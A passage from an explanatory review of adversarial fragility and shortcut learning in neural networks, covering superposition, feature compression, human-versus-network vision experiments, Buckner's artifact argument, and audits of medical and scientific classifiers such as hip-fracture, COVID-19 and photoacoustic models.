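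Gorton and Lewis then tested whether making networks more robust changes superposition. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. In these small networks, then, superposition and robustness affect each other.

For ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. Superposition is also difficult to measure, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. It reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of normally trained ones, which Gorton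 and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 features were active for ordinary images, 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after a many-step attack.

These results are weaker evidence than those from the small networks. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fragile features, so the network has fewer features to store. Superposition would then decrease even if the network became robust because it ignored those features. The many extra active features could also appear because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary images and describes unfamiliar activations badly. Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples but acknowledge that they can't measure its contribution in real networks.

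### Using too little of the evidence

According to a rival account, networks are fragile because they decide using a small part of the available evidence. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, illustrate this with d random points in d dimensions, each with a different class label. They assume the network outputs exactly 1 for a point's own class and 0 for every other class.

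With d = 10,000, the points are about 141 apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest training point withstands any perturbation shorter than about 70. In a linear network that meets the assumption, a perturbation of length about 2 typically changes the answer, and this length doesn't grow with d.

The network is so fragile because each class's output has to be zero at the other 9,999 training points. The output can therefore respond only to the one direction perpendicular to all of them. A training point has a length of about 100, but its component in that direction is only about 1, so an attacker needs to remove very little. The classifier that chooses the nearest point uses the training point's full length.

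*Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a short version of the work, compares the theory with trained networks. The theory predicts how much shorter an attack is than the direct route to the nearest point of the other class. In nine of ten networks with 12-dimensional inputs, the measured ratio of the two distances was within about 0.04 of the prediction. The tenth network had learned to use a different direction, so the prediction didn't apply to it.

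Much of this fragility comes from requiring exact zeros. A linear classifier could instead use each training point as the weights for its own class. With d = 10,000, the correct class would score about 10,000 and the others typically about 100 in magnitude, so the classifier would label every training point correctly. It would also be almost as robust as choosing the nearest point. Gao and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that its predictions match trained networks.

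Superposition lets irrelevant evidence affect the decision because directions overlap, whereas compression leaves most of the relevant evidence unused. Adding dimensions to a layer can remove overlap, but Gao and colleagues' limit on robustness is the same for any number of hidden units. This is consistent with the vision transformer results, in which a wider last layer hardly improved accuracy under attack.

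Gao and colleagues argue from the compression account that a non-robust feature may be one part of a robust feature, so removing it from the training data could discard evidence that a robust classifier needs.

### Interference without an attacker

Overlapping directions may also cause errors on ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the angles between concepts to predict which combinations a language model would get wrong, without first testing the model on them. For example, to predict whether a model could name the capital of Spain in Spanish, they estimated the direction of the fact from an English prompt and the directions for the language from Spanish texts.

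Lu and colleagues first measured the angles between concepts' directions in small networks that learned to carry out commands such as "jump twice", trained on 4% to 80% of the possible commands. The networks made more errors on commands whose concepts had closer directions. In larger language models, smaller angles were also associated with more errors on questions that take several steps and on recalling facts in other languages. The raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt, so the researchers had to subtract the average activations for each type to see the pattern.

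Like errors from shortcuts, these errors affect whole groups of inputs, but they don't require a misleading correlation in the training data. The evidence that interference causes them is correlational, because Lu and colleagues measured the angles without changing them. A concept that is rare in the training data might have a poorly separated direction and also be hard for the model to use for other reasons.

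### Whether understandable neurons rule out overlap

Researchers took superposition seriously partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Work from late 2026 suggests that such neurons are much less common than researchers had believed.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related jobs, when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the mixed neurons to ordinary training problems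 and weak tools, not to superposition.

Three other studies reached similar conclusions by different methods:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.
- In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
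- In a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

None of this rules out overlap between feature directions. Chan (2024), in *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity*, points out that neurons can respond to several things without superposition, for instance when features are perpendicular but don't line up with individual neurons. Conversely, directions can overlap even if every neuron has one clear job. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer, each block has 1,536 neurons that write to the residual stream, a shared list of 384 numbers, so the neurons' output directions must overlap.

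Linsefors (2026) makes a similar distinction in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

The new findings also come from ordinary inputs, where weak activations have little effect. An attacker might still combine many of them, much as an attacker on a linear classifier combines many small pixel changes.

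But the findings weaken the case for applying results from small artificial networks to real ones. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated concepts in one neuron. If that is typical, a smaller real network may represent fewer features, and its interference would not necessarily increase as it does in the small artificial networks. Attacking the original and improved versions of InceptionV1 would help test whether mixed neurons make a network more fragile.

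*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the interference formula's assumption that features add up as directions. Hewitt found a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths when added to its activations. Two other vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they may not resemble the features the model uses on ordinary text, although Hewitt sees no reason to consider other methods' vectors more natural. The formula is still exact for class scores, which are weighted sums of the last layer's activations. For features in earlier layers, it is an approximation that may fail under the unusual activations an attack produces.

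## Comparisons with human vision and the argument about artifacts

Calling a perturbation invisible or a feature meaningless is a claim about people as well as about a network. For several years, researchers mostly assumed the part about people without testing it. Experiments since 2018 have shown that people respond to some of the same patterns as networks do, but much more weakly.

### Images shown for a fifteenth of a second

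*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested 38 people on pairs of classes such as cat and dog. An image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then random patterns replaced it, and the subject pressed a button for one of the two classes. People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered images, so a weak influence can change their error rate. The brain also has little time to send signals back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones, which makes its processing more like that of the networks in the study.

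Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so the researchers relied on transfer from networks to people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks, and they gave the networks a first layer that blurs the image much as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to see. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The inverted perturbation had the same strength and texture but no longer lined up with the picture, and it hardly affected networks.

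Subjects made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, for what appear to be the same 38 people.

A visible perturbation might cause errors by hiding the cat's outline, so more errors don't prove that anyone saw a dog in a picture of a cat. Another group, given unlimited time, still misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hiding may explain some of the original effect. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by using pictures of something else, such as an aeroplane, that belonged to neither of the two classes on offer, so there was no correct answer to hide. Subjects chose the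 class that the perturbation was aimed at more often than they would have by chance.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. In the most careful version, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. People answered the two questions differently for the same pair of images, so they weren't just choosing the sharper or less damaged copy.

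Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people's choices matched the perturbation about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the smallest perturbations, 2 levels out of 255, their choices matched 52% of the time. The choices of a network that was not used to make the perturbations matched 85.3% of the time. If all the other choices were random guesses, the perturbation determined about 4% of the human choices at the smallest size and 71% of the network's.

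The human effect is statistically reliable but small (a Cohen's d of 0.18, meaning the average shift was about a fifth of the typical difference between people). It also appears only when the visible content doesn't determine the answer. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify the pictures, even with perturbations of 16 levels. Networks change their answers even on this simple task, so people and networks differ mainly in how much weight they give the faint pattern relative to the rest of the picture.

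### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict how a network would label images, most of which were not made with faint perturbations. The first of eight experiments used 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Subjects chose between the network's label and one taken at random from the other 47 images, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

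Zhou and Firestone suggest that people can distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is, while a classifier can't. For example, people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A network that has to pick from a fixed list of labels can't express that difference, so its strange answers may exaggerate how much its processing of images differs from human vision.

Agreement was much lower when subjects could choose among all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of subjects beat chance, but chance was one match in 48 images, so a subject needed only two matches to beat it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that the average subject agreed with the network on 10% of the images, and that no subject agreed on as many as half.

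Dujmović and colleagues also varied the wrong answers that people could choose from. The network labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, a "volcano". For that image, the wrong answers were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a similar glow. Across ten such images, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the wrong answers were chosen at random, they agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 999 alternatives available. People seem to have used colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels, which is a real but shallow overlap with the network.

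Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They argue that this failure might reflect the limits of eyes and screens rather than how people recognise objects. The later result at 2 levels weakens this argument, since it shows that people's eyes register changes nearly as small as the panda's. The human visual system apparently receives some of this information but gives it very little weight.

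### Shape and texture

Texture is the best-studied case of networks relying more on evidence that people treat as secondary, though it isn't a tiny feature. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 classes. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape.

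Texture is an effective cue on ordinary photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch network's top-five accuracy on such pictures was 10.0%, even after training on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

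Less drastic changes to training can also shift a network's preference from texture towards shape, so the preference for texture isn't built into convolutional networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), a ResNet-50's shape choices rose from 19.5% to 62.2% after longer training with blur, noise, colour distortion and less severe cropping. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Severe cropping probably encourages the use of texture because it cuts through an object's outline but leaves its surface visible.

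The original test may not have measured a preference at all. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the combined images are hard to recognise. When networks could choose from all their usual labels, they gave the shape's class for 4% of the images and the texture's class for 21%. A score based only on the ratio of these answers doesn't show how few there are, because 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%.

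Kim and colleagues also showed the images to 88 people and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, so people may have preferred shape partly because it was the only cue they could read.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raise further objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The borrowed textures included colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object. The human subjects answered by clicking on silhouettes, which could have drawn their attention to shape.

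Burgert and colleagues replaced the contest between cues with a test that removes one cue at a time. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, smoothed the surfaces to weaken texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

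| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, nearly matched the human results on all four measures.

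This conclusion assumes that shuffling and smoothing damage the evidence equally. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues tried to correct for the difference by comparing alterations that reduced the separation between classes by the same amount. They calculated this separation from a fixed set of handcrafted image measurements. In this comparison, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring the image than from warping it, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

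However, Jiang and colleagues changed more than the correction. They warped images instead of shuffling pieces, and used a blur that softens outlines as well as surfaces. At one typical setting of each, before any matching, the blur already hurt four of the five networks more than the warping did. Their measure of damage is also imperfect, because they fitted it to the same 800 clean pictures that served as its baseline.

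The dispute is partly about definitions. When an image is divided into a 6 × 6 grid, each piece is about 37 pixels wide, and the detail inside it could be called either texture or local shape. The evidence consistently shows that a ResNet-50 with basic training depends on small-scale detail much more than people do, and that different training reduces the gap.

### Buckner's argument

These experiments compare networks with people, but they don't settle whether people are right to ignore what the networks use. The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes up that question in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The argument has five steps:

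1. Some features that networks use predict the labels of new images, although people can't recognise them. The main evidence is the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.
2. Such features can't be random noise in the training set, because noise wouldn't help with new images.
3. It doesn't follow that they are properties of the objects in the pictures. A third possibility is a processing artifact, a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures.
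4. An artifact can be informative, but it misleads anyone who doesn't know where it came from.
5. Nobody yet knows the origin of most of these features, so scientists should neither discard them as errors nor trust them as discoveries until they have a theory of the artifacts that networks produce.

The Doppler effect illustrates the fourth step. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away. A listener who didn't know why might think the horn itself had changed pitch. Someone who knows the cause can use the shift to calculate the train's speed, and weather radar measures the movement of rain in the same way.

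Buckner's other main example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps to a new level, the sum overshoots that level by about 9% of the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot, but no finite number removes it. Engineers can use the overshoot to tell exactly when the signal jumps, but it makes their measurement of the jump's height wrong.

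The "riddle of induction" in the title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In his example, something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so past observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two statements predict different colours after that date, however. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have always used it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive.

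A network has no such history. The images that joined a digit to a vehicle posed a small version of the riddle, since both rules fitted every training example and only later images could distinguish them. Buckner argues that human habits are a poor guide here too. People did not evolve to predict how proteins fold, for example, so a feature they find unintelligible might still be the right one to use. Similarly, the colours that some birds see in plumage are real even though people can't see them.

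### How strong the argument is

The weakest part of the argument is its definition of an artifact. Buckner allows that what counts as an artifact may depend on a person's purpose. A lens flare is usually a flaw in a photograph, but a film director may add one for effect. If "artifact" just means an unwanted pattern, it isn't a third category alongside real patterns and noise. The causal definition in the third step is better, because researchers can test whether a pattern depends on the processing.

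Any function of the pixels that predicts labels on new images is, in a weak sense, a fact about those images. But the network may have formed that function only by mixing an informative feature with a useless one. Goh had called such mixtures containments, and Buckner describes them as likely artifacts.

Suppose a robust feature R has a usefulness of 0.9, an unrelated fragile quantity N has a usefulness of zero, and both have a variance of 1. If a network combines them into the feature 0.8R + 0.6N, that feature has a usefulness of 0.72. An attacker who can shift N by 2 with a tiny perturbation can lower this to −0.48. The combined feature is therefore predictive but fragile, even though N contains no information about the class.

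Mixtures like this can't fully explain the relabelling experiment, because the second network would have learned nothing about real images from perturbations that changed only N. Such mixtures better describe Nakkiran's perturbations, from which other networks learned nothing useful.

### What transfer between networks can show

An adversarial example that fools two networks might exploit a pattern in the data, or it might exploit an artifact that the networks share because they are similar, just as two cameras with the same lens produce the same flare. Stevinson and colleagues gave an example of the latter with small networks, where nearly all attacks transferred between networks that had arranged legitimate features similarly.

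Two experiments together would separate the possibilities. One trains a very different kind of network on the same data, and the other trains the same kind of network on data that someone has collected afresh with other equipment. The expected results are:

| Origin of the pattern | Different network, same data | Same network, new data |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | Pattern remains | Pattern remains |
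| How the data were collected | Pattern remains | Pattern disappears |
| How the network processes its input | Pattern disappears | Pattern remains |

A pattern that disappears in the middle column may still be real, because the second network may be unable to detect it, just as people can't see some bird colours. Buckner therefore recommends using many different methods, and also testing what happens when a feature is changed. On one cycle route through a forest, flickering sunlight reliably gave Buckner a migraine with a visual aura. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees. By contrast, if changing a feature of a protein changed how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the feature was not just an artifact.

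Existing results fill in part of the middle column, but the evidence is mixed. The relabelling experiment worked across several designs, but all of them were convolutional. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between training methods, which suggests that some of the patterns depend on processing.

People differ from the networks more than the networks differ from one another, but the faint perturbations still pushed people's choices in the predicted direction. Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from a convolutional network, whose design borrows from the visual system, with those from a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of an image directly and borrows much less. Both kinds influenced people, but when people chose between them, they picked the self-attention network's version as more like the target class about 60% to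 63% of the time. If the effect came from a quirk that brains share with convolutional networks, people should have favored the convolutional network's version, so at least part of the pattern is probably in the images.

The overlap between the patterns that networks and people find in images may be small. Dujmović and colleagues selected images that several networks confidently gave the same label, and people still seldom agreed with that label. Agreement among networks is therefore weak evidence that people would find the same pattern.

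### Processing artifacts and data artifacts

Images can contain patterns that are not part of the objects they show. The metal token at the edge of a hospital's X-rays, for example, is a data artifact, a pattern that comes from how the data were collected. It is in the file whether or not a network processes it, and any network given that part of the image could learn to use it.

The checkerboard pattern in pictures from early image generators is a processing artifact. The generators built a large picture from a small one by laying down overlapping patches. The spacing of the patches made them overlap unevenly, which produced a faint grid that matched nothing in the training photographs. Engineers reduced the grid by enlarging the picture in a different way.

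The two kinds of artifact need different repairs. Collecting X-rays without tokens would remove the first pattern, but collecting more photographs would not have removed the second, which required a change to the network. A pattern created by a network can also become an artifact of the data. When generated pictures enter another network's training set, their checkerboards are traces of how the data were made. If that network's task is to identify which generator produced a picture, as in the ResynthDB experiments, the checkerboards are evidence for the correct answer.

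## Audits of medical, scientific and text classifiers

Auditors check what a classifier relies on as well as how often it is right. They usually don't know which feature to look for, unlike an experimenter who has planted a shortcut, so they have to combine several tests that each give part of the answer.

### Four tests and what they prove

The simplest test is to run the classifier on data from another site. If its accuracy falls sharply, the original score overstated how accurate the classifier would be there. The drop doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, because the new site's patients may be harder to diagnose, or its doctors may define the disease differently.

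Auditors also train a second network to predict a nuisance variable, a factor that should not affect the answer, such as the scanner or the hospital. If the second network succeeds, the input contains this information, but the original classifier may not use it.

Another test compares error rates by group, such as the share of sick patients the classifier misses on each scanner. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues on chest X-ray networks that missed disease more often in under-served patients, although overall performance was acceptable. Such a comparison shows that error rates differ between groups but doesn't identify the cause.

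The most direct test is to hide or change part of the input. If changing only the metal token on an X-ray changes the answer, the network relies on the token. If a network trained on X-rays with the lungs covered can still predict the disease, something outside the lungs must predict the label. But a network trained on whole images may fail on covered ones simply because they look unlike its training images.

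*Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* arranges similar tests in a sequence. The auditor compares models on ordinary test data, tries them on an independent dataset, and then alters the training data or the model to check a specific guess about what went wrong. The paper developed this procedure for programs that predict whether two proteins interact. These programs did well on proteins from the interaction network they were trained on but poorly on others.

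### Hip fractures, COVID-19 and collapsed lungs

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues used outside data and a network that identified the hospital. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) added a test set in which the nuisance variables could not help predict fractures.

Researchers trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fracture, five patient traits and 14 facts about the hospital's routine, such as the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the scan as a priority. The networks could predict all 20 to some degree, with an AUROC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.78 for fracture. When the researchers chose test patients so that fracture was equally common across the patient traits, the AUROC for fracture fell to 0.67. It fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when they balanced the hospital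 variables as well.

This is strong evidence that the network's apparent skill came mostly from those variables. Balancing may also have made the test harder, since a patient without a fracture whose scan was urgent probably had some other injury. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes the scanner as predicting fracture with perfect accuracy. The perfect score was for identifying the scanner.

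A network like this could mislead a doctor even where the correlations hold. The doctor already knows the scan was urgent, and may count that fact twice by treating the network's output as independent evidence.

Many early datasets for detecting COVID-19 had a more extreme version of the problem, because the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections. Any trace of the collection predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data of this kind. The networks had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources and below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Taking both groups from the same region of Spain did not solve the problem.

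To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped parts of images between infected and uninfected patients. Swapping the letters that mark the left or right side of the body changed the networks' scores, as did swapping the shoulder region, whose appearance depends on how the patient was positioned. Maguolo and Nanni had earlier covered most of the lungs with a black square and found that networks could still tell the collections apart.

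Networks that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays may rely on the presence of a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a public collection of chest X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. A network's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

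A drain helps the lung re-expand, so treated cases should often be harder to recognise from the lung itself, but the network recognised them better. This suggests that the network uses the drain, though the comparison doesn't show this directly.

Skin photographs allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can photograph the same lesion twice. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial melanoma classifier on 107 harmless moles, with and without surgical pen marks on the surrounding skin. The marks raised the share misclassified as melanoma from 15.9% to 54.2%. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* probably refers to this result when it reports 40% more false positives, although the rate more than tripled.

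Cropping the marked photographs reduced the false positive rate to 2.8%, well below the rate for unmarked skin. Cropping must therefore have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by making the mole fill more of the picture. Comparing marked with unmarked skin gives better evidence of the ink's effect.

### Scanners of the same model

Hospitals differ in their patients, routines and equipment. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) focused on equipment in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, asking whether machines of the same model leave different traces. A photoacoustic scanner sends laser pulses into the body. The tissue absorbs the light and gives off ultrasound, which the scanner turns into a map of properties such as blood oxygenation.

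The researchers examined four MSOT Acuity Echo machines. Measurements in a water bath showed that three of them differed in sensor noise, laser energy and the signal from the probe's membrane. Patient images came from two machines. One had several broken sensors and added ring-shaped noise to its images. On the other, every eighth sensor registered signals slightly too early.

Bender and colleagues tried to remove these device fingerprints in five steps:

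1. They shifted the early signals back into line.
2. They filtered out much of the ring-shaped noise.
3. They averaged eight successive frames.
4. They replaced the broken sensors' signals with estimates from neighbouring sensors.
5. They moved each image so that the skin was at the same depth.

After the corrections, the main differences between images depended less on the machine. On a scale from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (the maximum), this dependence fell from 0.440 to 0.189. Dependence on disease went from 0.045 to 0.043.

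The machine therefore still accounted for more of the variation between images than the disease did. This comparison covers only the directions in which the images varied most, so it doesn't by itself show that the disease is harder to recognise. But networks trained on the images identified the machine with an AUROC of 1.0 and the disease with an AUROC of only about 0.77.

The score of 1.0 came from corrected images of 64 people, half from each machine. With only a 3 × 3 mm patch, about 1% of the image, the network still reached an AUROC of 0.98 when it received all six laser wavelengths. With a single wavelength, the AUROC was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.85). The fingerprint was spread through the image, so removing the visible rings and streaks could not eliminate it.

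These scores are for telling two machines apart, not four. The two were different versions of the model, so some of the fingerprint may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

### When the machine predicts the disease

Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Among the 295 people in their collection, the disease was almost equally common among people examined on each machine, and the published counts give a correlation of about 0.05 between machine and disease. So to study a shortcut, they had to set the correlation by choosing which people to include in each training set.

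Each training set had 96 people, with 48 from each machine and 48 with the disease. If a of the 48 sick people came from the first machine, the correlation is

φ = (2a − 48)/48

When φ is 0, the sick people were evenly divided between the two machines. When φ is 1, they all came from the first machine and the healthy people all came from the second. At φ = 0.25, 30 of the sick people came from the first machine and 18 from the second.

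Someone who knew no medicine could call everyone from the first machine sick and everyone from the second healthy. On data with the same correlation, this rule has an accuracy of (1 + φ)/2, which is 62.5% at φ = 0.25, 75% at φ = 0.5 and 100% at φ = 1. When the correlation is strong, the rule can easily be more accurate than a network that relies on signs of the disease.

At a correlation of 1 or −1, the networks labeled everyone from one machine sick and everyone from the other healthy, even on a balanced test set. Differences between the machines were already visible at a correlation of 0.25 and grew as the correlation increased. A network trained at −0.5 scored well on test data with a correlation of −0.5 or below, but its AUROC fell steadily as the test correlation weakened and then reversed.

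Networks trained without a correlation showed no significant difference between the machines. But the test set had only 16 people for each combination of machine and health, so a moderate difference could have failed to reach significance.

Maps of where the networks were most sensitive support the same explanation. Without a correlation, the networks relied mostly on the tissue in the centre of the image. As the correlation increased, they relied more on areas above the skin, where there can be no sign of disease. At a correlation of −1, the maps showed an arc like the ring-shaped noise, which suggests that the corrections had not removed all of it.

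The experimenters varied the correlation while keeping the numbers of sick and healthy people fixed, so the study shows that the correlation caused the networks to rely on the machine. The fingerprint occurred naturally, unlike a planted tint or digit. But the study doesn't show how often real medical datasets have such a correlation.

Some studies will have a correlation between machine and diagnosis by chance. If 15 sick and 15 healthy people are split randomly and equally between two machines, a correlation of at least 0.25 in either direction arises about one time in seven. With 96 people, it arises about one time in 40. A study that uses only one machine can also create a correlation, between diagnosis and the state of the machine, if it scans the patients first and the healthy volunteers after a sensor has deteriorated.

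### Ranking the suspects before training

Bender and colleagues took two terms from *Data AUDIT* (2023). An attribute's utility is how much information it gives about the label, and its detectability is how well a network can recover it from the input. These resemble the predictivity and availability that Hermann and colleagues varied. In the photoacoustic study, the machine was always highly detectable, but it became a shortcut only when the researchers gave it utility.

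The pneumonia data illustrate how to calculate a feature's utility, or how much it reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. About 10% of the X-rays show pneumonia, so the initial uncertainty is 0.48 bits per image. Knowing which hospital system an X-ray came from reduces this by about 0.15 bits, or roughly a third. Since the hospital system is also highly detectable, it would be a leading candidate for causing errors.

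*Data AUDIT* tested this kind of screening with hundreds of trained models and reports that the screening reliably found artifacts people could barely see. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extended the method from images to other kinds of data under the name G-AUDIT. G-AUDIT plots every recorded attribute by utility and detectability, so developers can see likely shortcuts before they train a model.

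The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026 that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration could use this tool to find hidden biases in medical data. In a set of images, the highest-risk attributes were image height, image width and year of collection. In health records used to study stigmatising language, the highest-risk attribute was clinical specialty, which ranked above the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

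The paper describes these rankings as hypotheses. An attribute can have high utility for a good reason, as a patient's age often does, and a network may not use an attribute that it could detect. The method can't rank attributes that nobody recorded, so a hospital that keeps no record of its scanners' faults could not have used it to discover the early sensors in the photoacoustic study.

### Automatic detectors and false alarms

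Other methods examine a trained network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each input. Cajas and colleagues collected more than 20 such methods and tested 12 of them on artificial embeddings, where they knew whether a shortcut was present.

Three of the 12 methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Four others never reported one, because they need information about training or predictions that artificial embeddings don't contain. When the shortcut was weak, five methods reported one, including the three that always did. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but the weak shortcut then went undetected.

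Cajas and colleagues then looked for traces of sex, age and race in the embeddings of chest X-rays. On one collection, six to eight of 13 methods detected sex, depending on the network. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was three to five of ten. On a second collection, only two or three of those ten methods detected sex.

Even perfect agreement would not prove that the networks relied on a shortcut. A person's sex affects the anatomy visible in a chest X-ray, so any detailed description of the image is likely to contain information about sex. The detectors test for information that remains after accounting for the diagnosis, which comes closer to showing that the information is detectable than that the network relies on it. To show reliance, an auditor has to connect that information to the network's decisions.

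### Diffraction patterns and knee X-rays

Scientific measurements can contain shortcuts too. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a study that Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026. They trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures, alpha and beta, in a titanium alloy.

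The input was an X-ray diffraction pattern. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly in particular directions, called Bragg reflections, that depend on the spacing of their atoms. Alpha and beta crystals have different reflections, and a physicist estimates the proportion of each crystal by comparing the strengths of their reflections. The background between the reflections should have little effect on the estimate.

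Both networks first learned from ordinary photographs and finished their training on the same 250 experimental patterns, but one also trained on simulated patterns in between. Their accuracy on ordinary tests was similar. Robustness tests and sensitivity maps showed that only the network trained on simulated patterns used the Bragg reflections, while the other used background texture and pixel noise.

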